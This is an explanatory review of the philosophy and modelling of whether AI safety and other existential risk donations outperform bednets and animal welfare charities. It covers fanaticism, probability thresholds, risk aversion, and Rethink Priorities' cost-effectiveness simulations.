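A threshold might also exclude unlikely futures, such as those in which humanity settles space or creates digital minds. Kosonen asks whether enough future people would remain for existential risk work to beat bednets. In her example, a donor could save 2.5 lives by spending $10,000 on bednets. The table shows how long humanity's expected future must be for other uses of the money to add as many lives. It assumes that 11 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 80 years, and it counts only people who live more than a century from now.

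| Use of $10,000 | Fall in extinction risk this century | Future lives needed | Expected lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

If humanity's risk of extinction is 0.38% a year, about twice the rate implied by Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity will last 265 years on average. Very long futures add little to this average, because humanity has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving for 2,000 years, and the years after that add less than two months. A donor could ignore the years after 2,000 and still prefer AI safety to bednets.

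The figure for AI is much lower than the others because Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. With Tarsney's low estimate of what money can achieve, the required lifespan would be about 91 million years. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's more favourable assumption, the donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is only 1 in 10 billion, a probability that Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored.

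### Judging one act or a joint effort

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible objections to their case for longtermism. They reply that people already act on small probabilities. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They assume that spending $1 billion would give society about a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is ten times higher.

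They find the case of a single donor less clear, because few ordinary decisions depend on odds of 1 in 10 billion. The closest example they offer is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which might lower the risk of death by one in a billion, though they admit that people may have other reasons for doing it. They tentatively trust our intuitions about society's effort more than those about tiny probabilities, which psychologists have found unreliable. Wearing a seat belt also requires almost no sacrifice, whereas people who object to fanaticism mainly object to the large sacrifices it can require.

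Kosonen has a more direct argument for considering the joint effort. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence stations could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but if they all fire, one of them will probably succeed. Firing has a small cost, so if every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

Kosonen thinks that ignoring probabilities below a threshold does not defeat longtermism, whichever of two options the threshold's defenders choose. If they tell the operators to consider what all the stations could achieve together, then AI safety donors should also consider their combined chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is not negligible. If they tell each operator to consider only one station, then their rule allows a disaster that the people following it could easily have prevented, which is a good reason to reject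 the rule.

A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about the paper, doubted that a utilitarian could accept the first option, because utilitarians compare the results of the actions open to them, which don't include other people's donations. Kosonen mentions the possible replies that people might have a duty to follow rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them, or that one person's choice might be evidence of what similar people will choose. The commenter asked why anyone should care about the results of a rule that others won't follow, and doubted that the evidence from one's own choice would matter enough unless it covered similar people across a vast multiverse.

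The size of the group matters too. The thousand donors who fund the $1 billion programme have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of achieving million-year effects, which is below the threshold of 1 in 100,000. If the group instead includes everyone who will ever fund AI safety, and they give $100 billion with the same results per dollar, their chance is 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. The rule doesn't specify which group to use.

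Considering donors together addresses the worry that each has little influence, but not the worry that lasting effects are very unlikely. Kosonen points out that if a huge number of people each paid Pascal's mugger, he would be no more likely to have magical powers than if one person paid. Similarly, if there is a one in a billion chance that any society can stay stable for a million years, that chance stays the same however many people donate.

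Voting is the most common comparison to AI risk work. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, says it is hard to find a view that undermines the main arguments for longtermist projects without also undermining those for voting, fastening a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. As Tarsney notes, a vote and an AI safety grant both slightly change an outcome that could already go either way. But a vote for one candidate almost never helps the other, while a grant might raise the risk it was meant to lower. Voting also takes only an hour or so, while a $1 million grant uses money that could save about 286 lives if spent on vitamin A supplements. And elected governments usually last only a few years, so voting is not a precedent for acting on a small chance of effects that last a million years.

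### Caring about the world or about one's own difference

The $1 million grant became worthless because the donor applied the threshold to the difference the grant makes. A donor could instead apply it to possible futures. Kosonen prefers a version called tail discounting, which ignores the extreme best and worst outcomes, as Tarsney's measure does. Tail discounting avoids a problem with simpler thresholds, where anyone can make an outcome improbable by describing it in enough detail. For example, extinction from an asteroid between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is far less likely than extinction from an asteroid this century.

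Suppose the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and humanity, if it survives, has a 1 in 100 chance of lasting a million years. The million-year future then has a probability of 0.9%. A donor who ignores only the best and worst 1 in 100,000 of possible futures still takes it into account, so even the $1 million grant keeps its full expected value. The donor would ignore lasting effects only if a lasting future were itself extremely unlikely.

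Other theories reduce the weight of small probabilities without ignoring them. The best known is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. List the possible outcomes from worst to best and call their values u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Start with the worst, then add each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

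Here P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as u₂, and so on. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse and would need a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, rather than 1%, to give up saving 10 for certain.

The values can be of whole futures or of the differences one makes. The table shows the value of the programme and the grant under several rules, expressed as the equivalent number of lives saved for certain.

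| Rule | $1 billion programme | $1 million grant | Share from million-year effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 81 million | 81,000 | 99% |
| Threshold of 1 in 100,000, own difference | 800,000 | 0 | None |
| Threshold of 1 in 100,000, possible futures | 81 million | 81,000 | 99% |
| r(p) = p², own difference | 160 | 0.00016 | 50% |
| r(p) = p², possible futures | 2.9 million | 2,900 | 50% |
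| r(p) = p^1.2, own difference | 5.2 million | 1,300 | 98% |

If probabilities are squared, the programme is worth about 18,000 times as much to someone who cares about how the world turns out as to someone who cares about the difference they make themselves. The programme raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.01%, which raises the square of that chance by 0.018 percentage points. For the first person, squaring therefore nearly doubles the value of saving the people alive now. It greatly reduces the value of the million-year future, but even without counting that future, the programme would be worth 1.4 million lives, compared with about 286,000 from the same money spent on supplements.

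The last row shows that risk aversion doesn't always rule out fanaticism. Someone with r(p) = p^1.2 is only mildly averse to risk, and nearly all the value they see in the grant comes from a one in a billion chance of million-year effects. Even with r(p) = p^2, a large enough future would outweigh everything else. To prevent this, one has to give very small probabilities no weight or limit how valuable an outcome can be.

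People who dislike uncertain probabilities also have to decide whether they mind uncertainty about how the world turns out or about how much difference they make. Suppose you will win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and you don't know how many of the balls are red or black. Someone offers you another $100 if the ball is black. You don't know the odds of this second bet, but accepting it guarantees you $100. Greaves and MacAskill think that altruists who dislike uncertain probabilities should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and they see no reason why preparing for pandemics would make it more so.

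In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference can conflict with it. Suppose that other people's work will save 100 lives if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. You can either save one more life whichever way it lands, or choose a project that reduces the number saved by 98 on heads and raises it by 102 on tails. The first option gives the world an even chance of 101 or 1 lives saved, and the second gives it an even chance of 102 or 2, which is better. But someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make would choose the first, because the second has an even chance of doing harm.

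Risk aversion about the difference one makes can also defeat a group's aims. Suppose that 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 10% chance of saving 20. A donor who squares probabilities values the gamble at 0.2 lives, so she saves the one person instead. If every donor does the same, they save 1,000 people in total, whereas if they had all gambled they would have saved about 2,000, with less than one chance in a million of saving 1,000 or fewer.

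This example makes AI risk work look safer than it is. Its gambles are independent, so the group is almost certain to do well, but AI safety donors are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe. The thousand donors in the $1 billion programme together have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The example shows that their individual risk aversion is a poor guide to what they should do as a group, but a group that dislikes small chances of success could still decline to fund the programme.

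The forum post *Better difference-making views* describes views that value making a difference but are meant to avoid these problems. It notes that most of them could support risky bets, including longtermist ones, even more strongly than maximizing expected value does.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

The calculations so far assume that a future with people in it is good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, drops that assumption. Most efforts that make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by a smaller amount. Someone who maximises expected value can accept that added risk, but someone who is averse to risk may conclude, from the same probabilities and values, that it would be better to hasten human extinction.

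Suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², the value of survival is −100 + 0.7² × 200, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. Under expected value, survival is better than extinction if the chance of a happy future is above 50%. This threshold rises to about 56% with the milder r(p) = p^1.2 and to about 71% with r(p) = p².

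Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, so people can't escape the conclusion just by being comfortable with risk. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) describes one line of thought behind such a requirement. When we take risks on other people's behalf without knowing how they feel about risk, perhaps we should be cautious by default, including in decisions that mainly affect future people. But it is hard to see how we could owe this caution to people who will exist only if humanity survives. A commenter on Pettigrew's forum post about the argument, *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, accepted that sufficiently risk-averse people should favour extinction but denied that everyone should. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction. He leaves open whether we should accept the conclusion or reject the longtermist assumptions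 behind it.

The permanence of AI outcomes therefore doesn't necessarily give a risk-averse person more reason to prevent extinction. If happy and miserable futures both last ten times as long, the choice between survival and extinction stays the same. If only the miserable one lasts longer, because a dictatorship can entrench itself more easily than a free society, even expected value favours extinction in the example. But risk aversion strengthens the case for making a surviving civilisation better. Raising the chance of a happy future from 70% to 71% adds 2 in expected value and 2.8 with squared probabilities. So preventing an AI dictatorship, or a takeover that leaves people alive in misery, may appeal to a risk-averse longtermist who has doubts about preventing extinction.

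### The costs of rejecting fanaticism

The main argument for accepting fanaticism is that the alternatives also have implausible consequences. The Global Priorities Institute's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a series of gambles. Suppose you are certain to save 1,000 people. Someone offers to multiply that number by ten in exchange for reducing your chance of saving them by 1% of its current level. This seems a good trade, and it still seems good each time the offer is repeated. After about 2,750 trades, you will almost certainly save nobody, but you have a one in a trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people.

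Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things. It can recommend the whole series of trades, which they call reckless. It can reject one of the trades, however much larger the new payoff is, which they call timid. Or it can rank each gamble above the one before it but not rank the last above the first. A donor who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 is timid and would refuse the 1,146th trade, even though it would lower the chance of success only from 1.005 to 0.995 in 100,000. According to Greaves and MacAskill, timidity also leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes our choices depend on events we can't affect.

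Thresholds can also lead people to choose an option that is sometimes worse than the alternative and never better. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that could extend humanity's future beyond the billion years it has left on Earth:

- Programme 1 has a 3% chance of giving humanity two billion years and a 2% chance of giving it five billion.
- Programme 2 has a 4% chance of giving humanity two billion years and a 1% chance of giving it five billion.

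The two programmes cost the same and depend on the same events. Programme 1 does at least as well whatever happens, and in one case it gives humanity five billion years while Programme 2 gives two billion. But suppose someone compares each programme with doing nothing and ignores any difference with a chance of 2% or less. They would ignore the five-billion-year outcomes of both programmes, and Programme 2 would look better because it has the higher chance of two billion years. The 2% threshold is unrealistically high, but a lower threshold leads to the same mistake when the probabilities are smaller.

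Tarsney makes a more general argument in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely outcomes, and you will save 100,001 people in each. Someone offers you a series of trades. Each trade saves one more person in every outcome but 100,001 fewer in one of them, a different one each time. If you would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of any loss, however large, in return for a certain gain, you accept every trade. After 100,000 trades, you have taken the large loss once in every outcome, so you will save 100,000 people whatever happens, one fewer than at the start.

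Someone who always prefers the certain gain can avoid this result only by rejecting at least one of three claims: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and that any outcome could be improved. Tarsney finds all three hard to deny. He acknowledges that the circle is less troubling if it is very long. Someone who ignores only differences in probability below one in a quadrillion would need a quadrillion trades to complete the circle.

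The argument also shows that two familiar ways of avoiding fanaticism don't work in general. Tail discounting still allows a donor to make large sacrifices for a tiny shift in probability between two likely futures, as it did for the $1 million grant. A limit on the value of outcomes can allow this too, if the best futures approach the limit but never reach it. If humanity is likely to survive and flourish, one more good deed adds almost nothing to a world near the limit, so a slight fall in the risk of extinction may be worth more.

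A strict maximum on value would more clearly limit how much persistence matters. Tarsney considers, but finds implausible, a view on which no outcome counts for more than a trillion long and happy lives. With 8 billion lives per century, humanity would reach that total in about 12,500 years. Preventing extinction would still matter a great deal, but surviving for a million years would count for no more than surviving for 12,500.

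Tarsney describes one rule that does reject fanaticism completely, which he calls quantile discounting. An agent following it arranges each option's possible results from worst to best, compares the options position by position, and chooses one that is better at nearly every position, however much worse it is at the rest. Under this rule, a sure benefit always beats a small enough reduction in the risk of catastrophe, even if the future would certainly last a million years. However, the rule can lead to circular preferences.

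### A middle position

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism shouldn't adopt a strict rule against it. Rationality might require neither fanatical preferences nor anti-fanatical ones. A donor with no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one could choose either, and then avoid later choices that would lead to a certain loss.

Tarsney's 2020 decision theory limits this freedom. Under it, we must prefer an option that gives the world a better chance of reaching every level of value. The theory also accounts for how little we know about the value the world will contain regardless of what we do. With this background uncertainty, a gamble can give the world a better chance of reaching every level of value than a certain benefit would.

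As a simplified example, suppose that the number of good lives in the world, apart from those you affect, is equally likely to be any number in a range of 10 billion. Saving one person for certain raises the chance of reaching a given total by 1 in 10 billion. A one in a million chance of saving 10 million people raises it by 10 in 10 billion. The gamble raises the chance by more for every total except those near the bottom of the range. Tarsney's theory deals with that exception by assuming that extreme background values are possible and not too rare. You should then take the gamble, which also has the higher expected value.

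The result changes when the probability is extremely small. A one in 100 billion chance of saving people, however many, can raise the chance of reaching any given total by at most one in 100 billion. That is less than the certain benefit achieves, so you may decline the gamble even if its expected value is enormous.

Whether lasting effects count in full depends on how wide the background uncertainty is. If it spans 10 billion lives, saving 80 trillion people counts for no more than saving 10 billion. If it spans 1,000 trillion lives, because there may be a lot of life elsewhere in the universe, 80 trillion lives count in full at most levels. People who are very unsure how much good and bad the universe contains therefore have less freedom to ignore a small chance of million-year effects.

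## Simulations that compare AI risk work with global health and animal welfare

A donor who wants to compare AI safety with bednets and hen welfare campaigns has to put human deaths, illness and animal suffering on one scale and estimate dozens of uncertain quantities. Since 2023, Rethink Priorities has built simulations for this purpose. Users can change one assumption at a time to help see how much of the case for AI risk work depends on long-lasting effects and how much on other assumptions.

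### How the cross-cause model works

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online tool that compares very different projects by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they avert per $1,000. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For animals, the model adjusts the suffering averted for the probability that the species is sentient and for its welfare range, an estimate of how intense its experiences can be relative to a human's.

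Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain input. The model draws a random value from each range, randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, and calculates a result. It repeats this 150,000 times. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of the samples get a value of zero. Cutting every result by 30% would give the same average, but it would hide how often the money achieves nothing, which matters to a risk-averse donor.

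In the part of the model that covers existential risk, a project can lower or raise the risk for only a few decades. In many samples, the project makes no difference because humanity would have survived those decades anyway or dies out despite the project. The long-term value comes from the few samples in which the project prevents extinction, since the benefit can then last as long as humanity does.

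By default, the model covers only 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If a user extends the period, humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, much as in Tarsney's cubic growth model. The team found that the value of existential risk work then depends mostly on how long humanity survives and how fast it expands, and little on the value of each individual life. Even a very small chance of fast expansion gives the work an extremely high expected value, as it does with Tarsney's minimum credences.

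### Why the averages change sign

When the team ran the model over a long future, the average value of an existential risk project was positive in some runs of 150,000 samples and negative in others. The average stabilized only with billions of samples.

Suppose a project averts extinction in three samples out of a million and causes it in one. A run of 150,000 samples will contain 0.45 averted extinctions and 0.15 caused ones on average. About 55% of runs will contain neither, and in those runs the project will look worthless. Of the runs with exactly one such event, a quarter will contain a caused extinction, which will make the project look disastrous. A billion samples would contain about 3,000 averted extinctions and 1,000 caused ones, enough to show that the project does more good than harm.

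The size of the future adds to the problem, because one sample with a vast population can outweigh all the others. A member of the Rethink Priorities team explained, in the comments on its forum post about the model, that the most extreme sample can determine the sign of the average. If projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs should have a negative average. Another commenter suggested calculating the value of survival separately and multiplying it by the change in risk, so that the estimate doesn't depend on rare events turning up in a random sample.

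Better computing can therefore fix the swings but not errors in the inputs. The model draws each input independently, although some may be related. Rethink Priorities warns that projects might have massively negative expected value if they are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly.

The simplified project also illustrates this. Suppose that slow and fast expansion are equally likely, and that survival is worth 1 unit with slow expansion and 1,000 with fast. If the project's odds are the same in both cases, its expected value is about 1,000 millionths of a unit. If instead it averts five extinctions per million and causes none when expansion is slow, but averts one and causes two when expansion is fast, it still averts three and causes one on average, but its expected value is about −500 millionths.

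### The default AI project

The model comes with example projects, including an AI "megaproject" that costs at least $8 billion. By default, the megaproject has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers existential risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, so the overall chance of success is about 1.9% and the chance of backfire is about 0.8%. A backfire raises the risk by 30% as much as success would have lowered it. A much smaller AI project lowers existential risk by between 1 and 55 in a million if it succeeds.

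One user recorded these results from the default settings soon after the release:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Samples with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor households | 1.7 | None |
| Work that just meets GiveWell's funding standard | 21 | None |
| AI megaproject | 154 | More than 99.6% |
| Campaign for chickens | 719 | 19% |

The AI project averts about seven times as many DALYs as work at GiveWell's standard, but only about a fifth as many as the chicken campaign. These results don't depend on a future of millions of years, because the model excludes effects after 1,000 years.

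Several people in the forum discussion thought the AI inputs were too pessimistic. One thought a success rate of about 3% was very low for a project costing more than $8 billion, and calculated that the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. Each billion dollars would remove slightly less risk than Todd estimated if that means 0.6% of a 10% risk, or several times more than Todd estimated if it means 0.6 percentage points.

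The team replied that money alone may achieve little. If alignment is very hard, even a large sum may not solve it, and if it is easy, someone will probably solve it without the extra money. Developers and governments would also have to adopt any solution. But the team agreed that a project of this size might be more likely to make a difference, good or bad.

Another participant noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters was about as cost-effective as the AI projects, although natural disasters are far less likely to cause extinction. The team answered that much of the project's value came from preventing smaller disasters. It also advised users to put very little trust in the default inputs, because its members had struggled to agree on them.

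Some critics also thought the model greatly undervalued the future. One wrote that it missed sources of value more than 10^20 times as important as biological humans, such as the minds that advanced technology could create. The reply was that users can enter larger populations, but doing so doesn't change the chance that a project works. Raising the value of the future won't persuade people who are unwilling to accept a low chance of success, and those who are willing already have enough reason to choose existential risk work.

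The comparison is also uneven over longer periods, because the model counts the later benefits of preventing extinction but not the later effects of bednets and animal campaigns. It covers extinction and smaller catastrophes but leaves out a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which are much of what MacAskill and others worry about.

### Two kinds of project and two periods

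Laura Duffy's Rethink Priorities study of risk aversion examines two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, one conservative and one higher-risk. The higher-risk project is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than the conservative one, but it achieves more in expectation. Neither project is specific to AI, so the results apply to an AI project only if it has similar odds.

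Duffy gives each project two possible periods of effect, with 90% confidence intervals of 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years. For donors who want to make a difference themselves, the period is the time until a nullifying event. For those who dislike uncertain probabilities or want to avoid the worst outcomes, it is how long the project keeps changing the level of risk. Assuming that a reduction in risk lasts 10,000 years is a much stronger assumption than a few decades, as in the cross-cause model, or the 50 years that Muñoz Morán considered a likely limit.

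The study covers three kinds of risk aversion:

- Difference-making risk aversion is reluctance to spend money that does no good or causes harm. Duffy uses two formulas. One ranks the possible effects of the donation and gives more weight to the worst, and the other gives harms more weight the larger they are.
- Ambiguity aversion is caution about uncertain probabilities. Here a reduction in risk counts as a benefit even if no catastrophe would have happened, but the least favourable estimates of the reduction get extra weight.
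- Aversion to the worst outcomes concerns the state of the world, not the donor's own effect. Duffy applies risk-weighted expected utility to eight bad states, which combine an existential catastrophe, great suffering among hens and great suffering among shrimp.

The table gives the main results from Duffy's revised calculations. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of value per $1,000, a score of 4 means 10,000, and so on. A score of −3 means a loss of 1,000 units. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column. The bednet figures are for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets.

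| Project | Expected value | Difference-making, by rank | Difference-making, by size of harm | Ambiguity aversion, lower | Ambiguity aversion, higher | Avoiding the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, long period | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 | 3.7 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Conservative, long period | 4.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Higher-risk, short period | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 2.3 |
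| Conservative, short period | 2.8 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Bednets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Judged by expected value, the long-lasting projects score far higher than the others, with about 100,000 and 40,000 DALYs per $1,000, compared with about 1,300 for cage-free campaigns and 20 for bednets. With moderate difference-making risk aversion, all four existential risk projects are worse than doing nothing. With ambiguity aversion, the conservative projects keep about half their value or more, while the higher-risk ones fall below zero at the higher level of aversion.

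The difference-making results in the table assume that a donor would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value would need just over 1%. Duffy found that even a donor who required only 3% would reject all the existential risk projects under the rank-based formula.

In Duffy's results, aversion to the worst outcomes shrinks the long-lasting conservative project's lead over cage-free campaigns from about 30 times under expected value to about six. This is partly because great suffering among hens, one of the bad states Duffy considers, is probably already happening. A project that might cause a catastrophe also makes one of the worst states more likely. For a donor who is strongly averse to ambiguity as well, both higher-risk projects are worse than doing nothing.

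### What persistence, long odds and backfire each do

Each long-lasting project's score is about 60 to 160 times that of its short-lived counterpart. This holds for negative scores too, so a longer effect makes a harmful project worse.

A simplified version of the rank-based formula helps to separate persistence from the other factors. Let s be the chance that a project averts extinction, b the chance that it causes extinction, and V the number of life-years at stake. Its value to the donor is

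V × [r(s) + r(1 − b) − 1],

where r(p) = p^1.54 gives the 5% threshold above. The table assumes that V is 1 trillion life-years, or 10 billion people for a century, and that s is one in a million.

| Project | Expected life-years | Value with difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of backfire | 1 million | 600 |
| No backfire, benefits last ten times as long | 10 million | 6,000 |
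| No backfire, chance of success ten times as high | 10 million | 21,000 |
| Backfires a tenth as often as it succeeds | 900,000 | −150,000 |
| The same, effects last ten times as long | 9 million | −1.5 million |
| The same, but only the chance of success is ten times as high | 9.9 million | −130,000 |

A low chance of success greatly reduces the project's value to a risk-averse donor but can't make it negative, whereas even a small chance of backfire can. In this example, the project becomes worse than doing nothing once it is more than about 1/2,600 as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it. Hardly any AI project could be shown to be that safe, since safety researchers disagree about which existing projects do harm.

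Ambiguity aversion penalises projects less because it applies to uncertainty about whether a project lowers the risk overall, not about whether it happens to prevent or cause a catastrophe. For example, a cautious project might have a 90% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 10% chance of raising it by half as much. A bolder project might have a 55% chance of lowering the risk by four in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by two in a million. The expected reduction is larger for the bolder project, at 1.3 in a million compared with 0.85. But if the donor squares the probability of the favourable case, the cautious project still counts as a reduction of 0.7 in a million, while the bolder one counts as an increase of 0.2.

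Among projects that do more good than harm, the ranking depends partly on how long their effects last. In Duffy's table, the short-lived conservative project has about half the expected value of cage-free campaigns and about 30 times that of bednets. If its value rises in proportion to how long its effects last, they would have to last roughly 600 years to match cage-free campaigns but only about 10 years to match bednets. For someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, these periods rise to roughly 5,000 and 80 years. The exact figures mean little because Duffy guessed many of the inputs, but the effects of an existential risk project need to last much longer to compete with animal welfare work than with global health work.

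The comparison with cage-free campaigns depends on how much hens' suffering counts. Duffy assumes a welfare range of 0.02 to 1, where 1 is the human level, and about a 90% probability that hens are sentient. If the welfare range is instead 0.01 to 0.04, cage-free campaigns are still probably more cost-effective than bednets, but by less than a factor of ten. The campaigns also risk causing harm, and at the highest level of risk aversion that Duffy tested with the size-of-harm formula, even they were worse than doing nothing.

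### Counting only the next few generations

Duffy's companion study for Rethink Priorities excludes the distant future by counting only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years. It considers 12 versions of a $100 million existential risk project. The table shows five of them, with the fall in risk measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Version | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Fall in risk per $1 billion if it works | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
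|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 806 |

On the same scale, bednets avert 19 DALYs. Cage-free campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs under the main welfare ranges for hens and 73 under the lower ones.

Versions 3 and 4 differ only in their backfire risk, the chance that an effect is harmful. Cutting it from 45% to 10% roughly doubles the expected value. The chance of having any effect seems to matter more, since version 3 is almost seven times as valuable as version 1, although version 3's backfires are also somewhat milder. But even slight difference-making risk aversion makes every version with a 45% backfire risk worse than doing nothing, including version 9, which has nearly the same expected value as version 7. The versions with a 10% backfire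 risk remain better than doing nothing under low to moderate risk aversion of this kind.

Duffy's results also show that existential risk work can be more cost-effective than bednets even if it has no effect on the far future. A project is ten times as cost-effective if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, after accounting for the chance that it fails or backfires. Clatterbuck's *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) cites surveys in which researchers typically expect an effective project to achieve between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion.

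Todd's estimate equals one basis point of risk removed per $1 billion. At version 4's rate of benefit, this would avert almost 120 DALYs per $1,000, about six times as many as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI is a tenth as large and would avert about 12, fewer than bednets. The comparison with bednets therefore depends on how much risk the money removes, even for a donor who counts several generations.

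Duffy found it much harder for the projects to beat animal welfare work. With the main welfare ranges, only the most implausible version was more than ten times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns. That version assumes that spending $1 billion lowers existential risk by 5 to 10 percentage points if the project works. With the lower welfare ranges, version 7 was also more than ten times as cost-effective.

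### Objections to the inputs and the risk models

Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses or considered judgements. The study also compares single donations at one point in time, and it leaves out diminishing returns to funding and side effects on other causes. The level of risk aversion has little evidence behind it either. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' post, Duffy explained that the moderate level came from personal intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents said they would need more than a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain.

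The choice of risk model matters more than these details because it can turn a project from one of the best into one of the worst. The most negative scores come from formulas that judge the difference one donor makes, and Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues consider that difference the wrong focus for altruists. Duffy also acknowledges that a donation might be a necessary part of a joint effort that prevents a catastrophe, a possibility the study doesn't model. This objection applies less to the ambiguity-averse results, which count any reduction a donation makes in the probability of catastrophe.

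In his review of the series of studies, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Jack Malde (JKM 2023) still preferred to maximise expected value. He accepted that the studies made the overwhelming importance of existential risk work look more dependent on unlikely scenarios, but he thought the alternatives to expected value had serious problems of their own. He would weight each theory by his confidence in it and add up the results, and he expected the huge numbers from expected value theory to dominate the total.

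Duffy's table suggests a difficulty for this approach, because a risk-averse theory can produce equally large negative numbers. For the long-lasting higher-risk project, expected value gives a score of about 100,000 and the rank-based difference-making formula gives about −200,000. If these units were directly comparable, the total would be positive only for someone more than two-thirds confident in expected value. For the long-lasting conservative project, the scores are about 40,000 and −6,300, so about 14% confidence would be enough. Nobody has shown how to compare the units, so it remains unsettled whether either theory swamps the other.

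Malde also criticized the studies for treating existential risk work in general. Later disasters or other people's work can cancel the effects of such work, but he suggested that the arrival of AGI might be an exception because it could lock in one set of values. JKM called for studies of particular interventions to find out whether any have lasting effects that nobody else would have achieved. Muñoz Morán, replying for the team, listed such studies among the promising directions for research.

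If Malde is right about AGI, the short periods in Duffy's study are too pessimistic for some AI projects. But if a project's outcome would be permanent, the harm from a backfire would be permanent too. So a donor who rejects a project because of its backfire risk would have no reason to accept it just because its effects last longer.

In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' leaders argue that ignoring the recommendations of all but one decision theory would require unreasonable confidence in that theory, possibly more than 90%. They plan to use several theories, don't take their models' outputs literally, and suspect that spreading resources across causes is usually wise. Their advice suits donors who are unsure about risk aversion, but it gives up some expected value if Malde's view is correct.

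### Later comparisons

In a 2024 talk, Clatterbuck applied the lessons about backfire to AI. She tentatively placed governance and the evaluation of AI systems among the safest options for risk-averse donors. She ranked a pause in AI development lower, because less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead, and ranked building new AI agents last. She said the ranking was speculative, and it includes no estimate of how likely each option is to backfire.

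In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The model compares eight existing funds, including an AI safety fund run by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy. It estimates each fund's benefits in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then combines recommendations based on 14 worldviews, which differ in the weight placed on animals, future people and the chance of doing harm.

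The weight on the last period can decide the result. If a fund produces 100 units of value in the next century and a million units after 500 years, a 1% weight on the later benefits still adds 10,000 units, a hundred times the fund's value in the next century. Duffy confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero gives funds that work on catastrophic risks a very large score, positive or negative. Someone with a highly risk-averse worldview and a 1% weight might therefore avoid a fund that could increase existential risk.

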